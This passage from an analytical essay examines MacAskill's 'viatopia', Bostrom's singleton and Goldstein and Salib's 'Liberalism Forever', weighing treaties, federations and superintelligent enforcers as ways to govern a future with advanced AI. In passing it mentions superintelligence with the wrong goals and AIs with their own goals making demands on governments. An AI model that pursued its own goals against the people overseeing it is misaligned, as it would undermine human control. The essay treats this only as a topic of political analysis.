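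MacAskill treats the long reflection as one of several possible viatopias. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which people move freely among communities with different ideals and no community can impose its ideal on the rest. MacAskill also drops the assumption that the waystation must last a long time, because superintelligence could do a vast amount of thinking in a few years.

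A shorter wait would be much easier to enforce, other things being equal. For the 200 actors considered earlier, the chance that nobody breaks the wait is about 13 percent over a century but 82 percent over ten years. However, superintelligence would probably make temptations to break the wait arise faster, as well as speeding up the thinking. If each actor had a 1 percent chance of breaking the wait per year instead of per century, the chance that nobody breaks it over ten years would be about 1 in 540 million.

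### Goods for any destination

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill suggests that there are "societal primary goods" too, and gives five examples:

- material abundance
- advanced science and technology
- the ability to coordinate well enough to prevent war and other contests that destroy more than anyone gains
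- the ability to benefit from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A society heading for a terrible future would also want abundance and low catastrophic risk, since abundance would help a totalitarian regime pay its police and low risk would help it last. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that would help a society steer toward a good future. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, and encourage and help people to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out over time in public debate, and the way people make decisions should help them get as much as possible of what they value. The structures that do all this should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls the list provisional.

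Wei Dai doubts that the conditions about reflection and debate can be met. He says people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He thinks meeting the conditions would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one so convincing that everyone accepted it. That may be more than is needed, since MacAskill hopes to reach a near-best future by compromise, which would require only some people to reflect well. But whoever organizes the public debate will still have to decide what counts as a better argument.

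Keeping options open also conflicts with stability, since one of the options is to overturn the structures that keep them open. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he sometimes uses the term "lock-out" for locking in a process that is deliberately open-ended. The US Constitution is an example, at least ideally, and a ban on settling other star systems before 2100 would be another. Wiblin noted that easy lock-in would make such a process easier to protect but bad outcomes harder to avoid.

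### Stability and supremacy

On MacAskill's lists, stability and the ability to coordinate come closest to Bostrom's two powers. Bostrom's singleton can prevent *any* threat to its existence and supremacy, whereas MacAskill asks only that the structures be hard to overturn, and nobody within them need be supreme. A constitution that three rival governments wanted to keep would be stable in MacAskill's sense. To be a singleton, the three would also have to be able to stop a fourth government, or one of themselves, from outgrowing the rest.

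Bostrom's other power is effective control over the major features of the domain, such as taxation and territory. This overlaps with the ability to coordinate, because either could prevent an arms race. But the ability MacAskill describes covers only war and similar contests, and countries can have it without anyone being able to make them use it. Two governments might know how to disarm and check each other's arsenals, but one might still refuse to do so.

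How much these differences matter depends on what a defector could do. Structures that usually hold may be enough if the worst result is a destructive war, but they would have to hold every time if one defector could kill everyone. MacAskill's condition would then need Bostrom's stricter "any" in place of "easily".

### Three possible viatopias

The essay doesn't describe a particular viatopia, so suppose there are three, each with superintelligence, great wealth and a ban on weapons that could kill everyone.

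In the first, three rival powers have signed treaties and inspect one another. As an example of what such powers might do, MacAskill mentioned that if the United States and China both decided AI had become too dangerous, they could bring their chips to Switzerland and destroy them together.

In the second, every country belongs to a federation. Members run most of their own affairs, but the federation can tax them and has a court and an armed force stronger than any coalition they are likely to form. In the third, a superintelligent system could do far more but enforces only a few rules against mass killing, conquest and holding people who want to leave.

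| | Rivals with treaties | Federation | Superintelligent enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it bind everyone? | No, only members that stay | Yes | Yes |
| Can it stop rivals from arising? | No | Yes, while its force is the strongest | Yes |
| How many decide at the top? | Three governments | Possibly billions of voters | Whoever can change its rules, perhaps nobody |
| Can anyone revise or end it? | Yes, any member can leave | Yes, by amendment | Only if its designers allowed it |
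| Is it a singleton? | No | Yes | Yes |

The first world could still be a viatopia. Suppose its future will be worth 80 percent of the best if the treaties last until people settle the biggest questions, and nothing if the treaties fail first. Suppose also that each of the three powers has a 1 percent chance per year of breaking them. If the questions take 15 years to settle, the expected value is about 51 percent of the best and the world qualifies, but at 16 years the value falls to about 49 percent and it doesn't. Whether rival powers are enough can therefore depend on how long the waystation lasts, which MacAskill leaves open.

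The federation fits MacAskill's conditions best, because it can survive a member's change of mind and still amend its own laws. To survive one, it needs an army strong enough to enforce those laws against any member. Otherwise, its court could only tell a powerful member that it had broken the law, and the federation would be little different from the treaties. But that army would be the strongest in the world, and anyone who captured the federation would control it.

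The third world resembles Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice. Forethought's September 2026 post *A nightwatchman on every probe*, subtitled "Superintelligent surveillance to prevent galactic anarchy", took up a related idea for space. Stability and open options conflict most sharply in this world, because the system's designers settle its rules for good unless someone can change them. If a council has that power, it is the real government and the system enforces its decisions.

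MacAskill's essay neither favors nor excludes any of these worlds. He counts a world's whole history, so on some moral views the way it began would matter. A federation that countries formed by agreement might be a viatopia, while an identical one that began with a conquest might not be.

### Who would hold power

Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentration of power or wealth. MacAskill addressed this in the interview a month later, saying that the design of a viatopia depends on how widely power is spread and who has it, whether one society, all humans, AI systems or future generations. It also depends on when people make the major decisions and whether they do so by voting, auction or another method. He put more weight on these questions than on his own answers, which keep changing, but told Wiblin that he is "very pro distribution of power".

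MacAskill admits that many people who worry about existential risk would rather concentrate power, and says their view isn't insane. If many actors could each build a deadly bioweapon or a superintelligence with the wrong goals, humanity might be safer with only a few powerful actors, or just one. This is close to Bostrom's case for a singleton. MacAskill replies that a single ruler would probably have mistaken values even after reflecting on them, and would be less likely to reflect well, because people tend to improve their values by dealing with others who can push back. That is a good argument against a single ruler, but not against a federation with billions of voters, which would also be a singleton.

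MacAskill also thinks one actor is less likely to leave the others far behind than people used to assume. Ten years ago, many expected AI to go from far below human level to far above it in days or weeks. He cited estimates by his colleague Tom Davidson and others that automated research might fit five years of progress into one, with perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of a much bigger leap. Slower progress gives others time to react. He also said Nvidia already limits how many chips it sells to any one company, to keep its customers competing. If he is right, a world of rivals with treaties is more likely to arise, but that doesn't make it more likely to last.

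Wiblin compared viatopia to founding a country by first agreeing to hold a constitutional convention and leaving the laws until later. MacAskill called this a great analogy and cited the American convention of 1787, in which about forty people in a room agreed on a set of procedures. But the analogy favors a federation backed by force, because that convention replaced a loose league of states with a government that could tax people and raise an army. Rhode Island sent no delegates and joined only in 1790, after the Senate had voted to cut off its trade. The Constitution didn't say whether a state could leave, and the country settled the question by civil war.

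MacAskill came closest to naming a governor when he discussed moral public goods, which people would vote to fund together but won't pay for alone. He doubted that advanced AI would stop free-riding, and said this seems to be a reason for "having a leviathan", something that can make binding laws, perhaps with everyone voting on them. Asked whether the far future would need one, he said it was unclear. He firmly prefers the coalition of democracies in his January note to a project run by the United States alone, but is agnostic about whether it would be better than regulated private companies.

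### Attempts to fill in the design

MacAskill promised further essays on what a viatopia might concretely look like. Forethought's list of his articles shows that between February and April he wrote instead about moral public goods, the character of AI systems, practical projects to prepare for AGI, and population ethics. Others have meanwhile made their own suggestions.

Simon proposed relying on markets. Governments would ensure there was more than one superintelligence, tax harms to other people, and otherwise let a good future emerge. Ord replied that economists have proved less than this about markets. A perfect market reaches a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing, but billions of people might still be poor. Getting from there to the best outcome could take a huge transfer of wealth. Simon agreed that redistribution matters. The proposal would avoid choosing a destination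 for everyone, but it would need an authority able to break up and tax the most powerful company in the world, even if that company controlled a superintelligence.

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) explicitly names a government. The article classifies worlds by how well communities preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas cross their borders. One expansionist culture could absorb the rest if cultures were weak and borders open, while strong cultures with closed borders would stop people from leaving bad societies. Ramsahoye wants strong cultures and fairly open borders, but Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the article, explains that it is hard to have both because defenses that keep a hostile culture out also trap a community's own members and cut them off from better moral ideas.

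Ramsahoye's solution is a democratic world federation that guarantees people's freedom to leave and to start new communities, and that restrains cultures bent on taking over the others. AI representatives of each culture would negotiate in a "moral parliament". Countries should reach this arrangement voluntarily, but the federation might have to use nonviolent means to dismantle a regime that trapped its people. It would also have to exclude or even eliminate expansionist cultures if defenses against cultural manipulation turned out to be too weak.

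Ramsahoye doesn't explain how anyone could dismantle a well-armed regime without violence. The exceptions also cover the cases where voluntary cooperation is most likely to fail, which lends some support to Goldstein and Salib's warning in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that viatopia sounds liberal in the abstract but risks becoming illiberal in practice. Ramsahoye also uses "viatopia" for something less demanding than MacAskill does: a first stage with just enough coordination for existential security. On MacAskill's own figures, that stage would not meet his definition.

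### Who "we" are

One reader of Forethought's newsletter complained about the essay's ambiguous "we". If "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, the reader wrote, "we" would already have had it. Another asked whether viatopia should go "all the way down", with society always improving and never settling on a final answer. That would make the waystation permanent, which would be much harder for rivals relying on treaties to sustain. At the rates used above, their treaties would have about a 5 percent chance of lasting a century.

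The formal definition, taken alone, moves away from the singleton, because rival powers could satisfy it for a while if the odds were good enough. MacAskill's other conditions are more demanding. A capable state that stayed out could raise catastrophic risk for everyone, overturn the structures, or settle the galaxy and so rule out most of the futures he wants to keep possible. He doesn't propose a defensive technology that would make such a state harmless, or say who should stop it.

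The essay therefore implicitly retains the singleton. The evidence for this is weaker than for *What We Owe the Future*, because MacAskill calls his list provisional and thinks the waystation might be brief. In the interview he moved toward reframing the singleton. A leviathan whose laws everyone voted on would spread power widely, and its laws would still bind the people who voted against them, but he had not decided whether a viatopia should have a leviathan.

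## Plural values under common rules: the liberal challenge

MacAskill wants the future to be plural, no matter who governs a viatopia. "Plural" can mean that people live by different moral and religious values, or that there are many centers of power and no single authority can overrule the rest.

Shared values and a common authority can each exist without the other. For centuries, Orthodox Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire kept their own religious courts, while a single sultan commanded the army. In the seventeenth century, England and the Dutch Republic were both Protestant trading nations, yet they fought three wars in little more than twenty years.

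A singleton rules out only one kind of plurality, the existence of several independent powers. Bostrom's singleton need not be monolithic, and he thought a superintelligent one might even increase its internal diversity if that served its purposes. MacAskill's morally exploratory world needs many values, and his argument against a single ruler supports sharing power among many people. A single world government could meet both requirements if its laws were tolerant and everyone could vote.

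*Liberalism Forever*, published in August 2026 by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, is about which institutions could hold such a world together. Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democratic government are the best way to run the far future, and that longtermists have underrated both. They call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that they sound liberal in the abstract but may be illiberal in practice.

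### Why markets and elections might last

Goldstein and Salib compare longtermists to Marx, who saw wages under pressure and capital piling up in a few hands, and concluded that society had to move beyond capitalism. Instead, wages rose and democracies built welfare states, in ways nobody could have predicted in detail. They think longtermists also project a dangerous trend forward and leave out the institutions that would respond to it. In an episode of Forethought's podcast, also called *Liberalism Forever*, they described their view as a null hypothesis that today's institutions may already hold most of the answers.

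Goldstein and Salib call the view "long-term liberalism", a phrase Schmidt (2023) had already used in *The Freedom of Future People* for the claim that freedom, including that of people in the far future, should be a central political goal. Goldstein and Salib focus on institutions, and say much less about what those institutions should aim to produce.

They take the standard arguments for markets and democracy and ask whether advanced AI, explosive growth or the settlement of space would undermine them. One argument for markets is that prices draw out knowledge that people can't put into words and reveal only when they choose among goods at particular prices. An AI planner might be much better than a market at processing such knowledge but would still have to obtain it. Some market failures should shrink. AI could make contracts cheaper to write and monitor, and people who expected to live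 for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to care about the distant future.

Goldstein and Salib concede that one argument for democracy, that large electorates improve accuracy, will weaken if technology makes individual predictions very good. But they think another argument, that voters can remove bad rulers, will become stronger, since policy will be more uncertain and a long-lived dictator could keep a mistake in place for longer.

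They also draw on selectorate theory, which explains a leader's spending by the number of supporters the leader needs to stay in power. With a billion dollars, a dictator could give 100 generals $10 million each. The same money shared among 50 million voters would be only $20 each, so an elected leader does better to spend it on roads or research that benefit everyone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that two groups who both wanted as many galaxies as possible would have little to trade. Goldstein and Salib improve on them here by arguing that such groups could still specialize. One might study propulsion while the other worked out how to turn matter into computers. Both would then reach and use more of the universe before its expansion carried the rest out of range. Rivals who want the same thing could therefore bargain, though they would still have to agree who gets the extra galaxies.

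### Growth during the wait

Goldstein and Salib object that the long reflection would have to block even modest economic growth. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years, and growth on that scale brings radical change. They argue that people could spend the 200 years preparing for such change only if somebody first prevented it.

Hanson had made a broader version of this objection, about ordinary drift. Ord replied that only radical steps, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, would have to wait, and his reply applies here too. Under a ban on leaving the solar system, 3 percent annual growth could still continue for a long time. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so an economy that already used all the sunlight falling on Earth could increase its energy use by 3 percent a year for about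 700 years before it needed another star.

A wait of 200 years would leave room for all the growth in the example, but a wait of 10,000 years would not, unless growth stopped depending on energy. Delaying superintelligence would require its builders to give up the fastest growth anyone had ever achieved, right from the start. Goldstein and Salib are right that a liberal society would find this hard to enforce, but the difficulty comes from the particular things Ord wants to delay, which do not include 3 percent growth.

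They also consider whether the long reflection has already begun, since liberal societies have debated values for centuries. Its supporters, however, are proposing something new, which is a delay. People can debate freely and still have no way to stop someone from acting before the debate is over.

On the other reading, a superintelligent AI does the reflecting, completing the equivalent of millions of years of human thought in an hour. If its conclusions shock everyone, society can impose them anyway, which is illiberal. Or it can let the AI argue for them like any other participant, in which case the AI may persuade hardly anyone. MacAskill's 2018 position, which initially left the final judgment with humans, was closer to the second option. In the podcast episode, Goldstein and Salib preferred giving the vote to AIs with their own values over deferring entirely to a superintelligence.

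### A coup with a one-in-five chance

Goldstein and Salib object to viatopia's threshold, an expected value of half the best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group with good morals could try to seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The plan has a 20 percent chance of success, which would produce a society worth 50 percent of the best. Keeping markets and democracy is certain to produce a society worth 45 percent. The first two rows of the table give their figures, which treat a failed coup as worth nothing. The third row changes the odds.

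| Plan | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value | Chance of reaching a viatopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Liberal path | 100% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Coup with better odds | 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 95% |

Only the coup offers any chance of a viatopia, but the liberal path has more than four times the expected value. Goldstein and Salib say they aren't certain which a supporter of viatopia should choose.

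The definition doesn't settle this, because it classifies societies and leaves open how to choose between gambles. Anyone who wants the highest expected value will take the liberal path. The coup appeals only to someone who wants to maximize the chance of crossing the threshold. MacAskill rejects Bostrom's Maxipok rule because it is based only on a chance of this kind, so he has good reason not to choose that way here.

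MacAskill's essay is easy to misunderstand in this way, because he calls viatopia a north star and writes that people should make decisions that "move us towards viatopia". But he has put the present world's expected value at about 8 percent of the best, so a guaranteed 45 percent would already be most of the way to viatopia.

MacAskill's opposition to autocracy makes the coup even less attractive but does not rule it out. He has a low opinion of people who seize absolute power, which is a reason to doubt that the group's rule would be worth anything close to 50 percent of the best. That would not persuade someone who was sure this group was different. Counting a society's whole history also does not rule out the coup for anyone who cares only about results.

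Goldstein and Salib have the same problem. They favor whichever institutions are likely to produce the most value, and that standard favors the coup once its chance of success exceeds 90 percent, as in the third row. They would presumably reply, as MacAskill could, that no real conspiracy has such odds, and history supports this. But both objections to the coup then depend on an estimate of what people do with unchecked power. A liberal who believed that people have a right to choose their government whatever the odds would have a stronger objection, but Goldstein and Salib don't argue from such a right.

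### Keeping anyone from becoming dominant

On value lock-in, Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution in history has had the dominance that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. The important question is therefore how an institution could gain it, and they think this is more about politics than technology. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist largely to keep anyone from gaining such a position. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for an institution to become dominant if AGI emerges in liberal democracies.

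They are also skeptical that the world's powers would create one by agreement. Contracts, laws and elections already let people commit themselves for longer or shorter periods, and it isn't clear why anyone would prefer a commitment that AI systems enforce forever. This is a fair challenge, but people accept losing an election because they expect to have another chance. If the next winner might use superintelligence to prevent one, a permanent bargain might look safer than another election.

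The larger difficulty is that the liberal safeguards work only inside a country. In 1901 Britain had competitive elections and independent courts, and it ruled nearly 300 million people in India who could not vote for its Parliament. A democracy with an overwhelming lead in AI could follow its own constitution and still dominate everyone else. Its voters might restrain it, but they would be deciding for people who had no say.

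The safeguards may also fail at home if a single project gets far enough ahead. Goldstein and Salib's discussion of AI taxes shows what they rely on. Other writers fear that a state living on taxes from AI profits would lose interest in its citizens, as some oil states have. Goldstein and Salib answer that those states own the oil themselves, whereas a democracy would be taxing companies owned by its citizens, who could still vote. If one company owned all the AI labor, they say, expropriating it and sharing out the proceeds would be politically easy.

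It might be politically, but somebody would still have to enforce the vote. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, only the government had an army. A company whose AI ran the government's own offices and weapons would be in a much stronger position. In the podcast episode, Goldstein and Salib discussed why AGI could make autocracy more competitive. Loyal AI soldiers and officials would remove the ruler's need for human supporters, so in the terms of selectorate theory, the dictator would no longer have to pay even the 100 generals.

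A similar problem affects another of their arguments for democracy, which comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich may promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is hard to take back. If AI made revolt hopeless, the rich would have no reason to promise anything.

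Goldstein and Salib reply that the danger of revolt might grow instead. AIs with goals of their own might make demands, or ordinary citizens might be able to afford powerful weapons, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world. But a weapon that let citizens frighten a government into sharing its wealth would also let one of them kill millions of people for some private reason. If the world is vulnerable in this way, that is a much better argument for the kind of authority Bostrom described than for democracy.

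How serious these problems are depends mainly on the size of the lead. In the first possible outcome listed in Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, competitors soon catch up and existing governments handle AGI without much difficulty. Courts and legislatures would then have time to act, and Goldstein and Salib's confidence would be reasonable. But MacAskill is worried about the case in which someone gets far ahead, and an institution that prevents dominance only when nobody does so would not help there.

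Goldstein and Salib also argue that lock-in may not matter very much. Markets serve people's preferences even when everyone is selfish, so a future with fixed and mediocre values might still go well. Here they disagree with Joe Carlsmith (2025), who asked in a talk titled *Can goodness compete?* whether good values might be inherently disadvantaged against rivals such as "locust-like" ones. They quote him as assuming that a good future needs at least some power in the hands of agents who are trying to make things good.

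They admit that lock-in would be more worrying if well-being depends on something other than satisfied preferences, such as pleasure or friendship. Even on their own theory, it would be worrying if the locked-in values decided whose preferences counted. Markets respond to people who can pay, so a society that permanently treated digital minds as property could have perfectly efficient markets while most of its minds had no money and no vote.

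### Who owns the stars

MacAskill fears that whoever reaches resources in space first will keep them indefinitely, an outcome he calls "seizers keepers". Goldstein and Salib think he worries too much about how those resources are first divided. Carnegie and Rockefeller had enormous early leads in steel and oil, but neither U.S. Steel nor Standard Oil dominates world markets today. Owners can sell to people who will use a resource better, others can invent substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies.

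They therefore favor property rights over clear, medium-sized portions of space, even if these go to whoever arrives first. Common ownership tempts everyone to overuse a resource and gives people little reason to improve it. Dividing space equally among all people would create so many tiny shares that any large project would need the consent of a vast number of owners, a few of whom could hold out for a high price. In the podcast episode, they suggested auctions as another alternative to equal division. They also doubted that anyone could monopolize energy in space, because newcomers could always add more collectors around a star.

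Some of Goldstein and Salib's criticism is aimed at proposals nobody has made. As they acknowledge in a note, MacAskill raised common ownership and equal shares without endorsing either. In *How to make the future better*, he asks what fraction of space should become private property and what fraction people should govern together. Goldstein and Salib also grant that communities can sometimes manage a commons by themselves, as the fishers of Alanya did.

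Still, they have a good point about transaction costs, and a bad first division of space would matter less if owners could trade freely. Free entry is the weaker assumption, because newcomers can add collectors around the sun only if the country that got there first lets them through. In a Forethought podcast episode released in November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They considered whether the country could lock its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back with jamming, lasers or strikes on launch sites.

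There would also be no substitute for space itself. Standard Oil's customers could eventually buy from someone else or heat their homes with electricity, but someone who owned every star within reach would have no competitors. The remedy would be to break up the monopoly, but the owner of a well-defended star system might refuse to comply.

A settler who can hold a planet only by fighting off intruders possesses it, but legally owns it only if some authority will uphold the claim. Goldstein and Salib's plan for space therefore depends on an authority that can register claims, settle disputes and enforce its decisions against even the strongest claimant. Bostrom gives the allocation of territory as an example of what a singleton would control.

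### A federation of planets

Goldstein and Salib briefly imagine what liberalism might look like if it lasted. Humans and AIs live on countless planets across much of the region anyone from Earth could ever reach. They trade with one another and govern themselves democratically, and some planets get little outside input. "Large swathes" of this region have agreed to the basic constitutional ground rules needed for peaceful relations. The planets belong to many levels of federation, and levels that cover more territory require less of their members.

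Taken literally, this is not a singleton, because the ground rules cover only those who have agreed to them, and at the widest level they may amount to very little. Whether it is one in practice depends on what the other members can do when a planet starts building a fleet to conquer its neighbors. If they can only expel that planet, the ground rules are a treaty, and peace lasts only as long as every well-armed planet wants it. If they can stop the fleet and prevent any other power from outgrowing the federation, the federation has both of Bostrom's powers. Provided no independent power lay within reach, it would then be a non-monolithic singleton, however few rules it had and however many voters controlled it.

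Distance makes the second version hard to run as a democracy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so collecting votes from the whole galaxy could take 100,000 years, and announcing the result could take as long again. The fleet would arrive long before the vote was finished. A federation of that size would need local enforcers, with instructions that the voters had settled far in advance and could hardly change in time. Such a federation would be closer to the durable institution in *AGI and Lock-in* than to any existing parliament.

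Elections create a need for common rules too. MacAskill has pointed out that if digital beings could vote, they would soon have almost all the votes, because they can multiply so much faster than humans. Goldstein and Salib take this seriously, since anyone with enough computing power could manufacture voters. Their possible remedies include:

- denying the vote to AIs that only do what a particular person wants
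- capping the share of votes that AIs can have in total
- limiting how fast AIs may reproduce
- requiring new AIs to vary at random in their ideology, or to have basic liberal values installed

They think many of these rules would have to go into a constitution, beyond the reach of an ordinary majority.

Suppose ten planets with 10 billion voters each belong to a federation in which every vote counts equally, and one planet ignores the limit on reproduction. After its electorate has doubled four times, it has 160 billion votes against 90 billion for the other nine combined, so its voters can pass any law they like. The limit works only if someone can enforce it on every member. Fixed vote shares, like those in MacAskill and Hadshar's coalition, would be one way to avoid this problem.

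Installing liberal values in new voters is a stranger remedy. It would protect the federation from citizens who wanted to abolish elections, but only by settling in advance what much of the electorate could come to believe. Goldstein and Salib defend democracy partly because it lets people correct their errors, including errors in their institutions. A society that designed its voters to approve of its constitution would find it harder to discover that the constitution was wrong. This proposal from two of MacAskill's critics raises his lock-in paradox again, and they don't discuss it.

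*Liberalism Forever* implicitly retains the singleton, at least for space. Its markets need an authority that can uphold property rights against the largest owner, and its elections need one that can stop a member from manufacturing votes. An ordinary government can do both within a single country, but in space one capable power that stayed outside the common rules could defeat both aims. Goldstein and Salib don't say who would deal with such a power.

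They could avoid this verdict by accepting that liberal societies will sometimes lose a region to an autocracy, since they want only the institutions with the highest expected value. Ord could not accept such losses, because his safeguards must hold for thousands of centuries. Accepting them would be a real retreat from the singleton. But they would then have to rely on the chance that no autocracy ever grew strong enough to take the others, and they themselves give a reason to think that AGI would make autocracies stronger.
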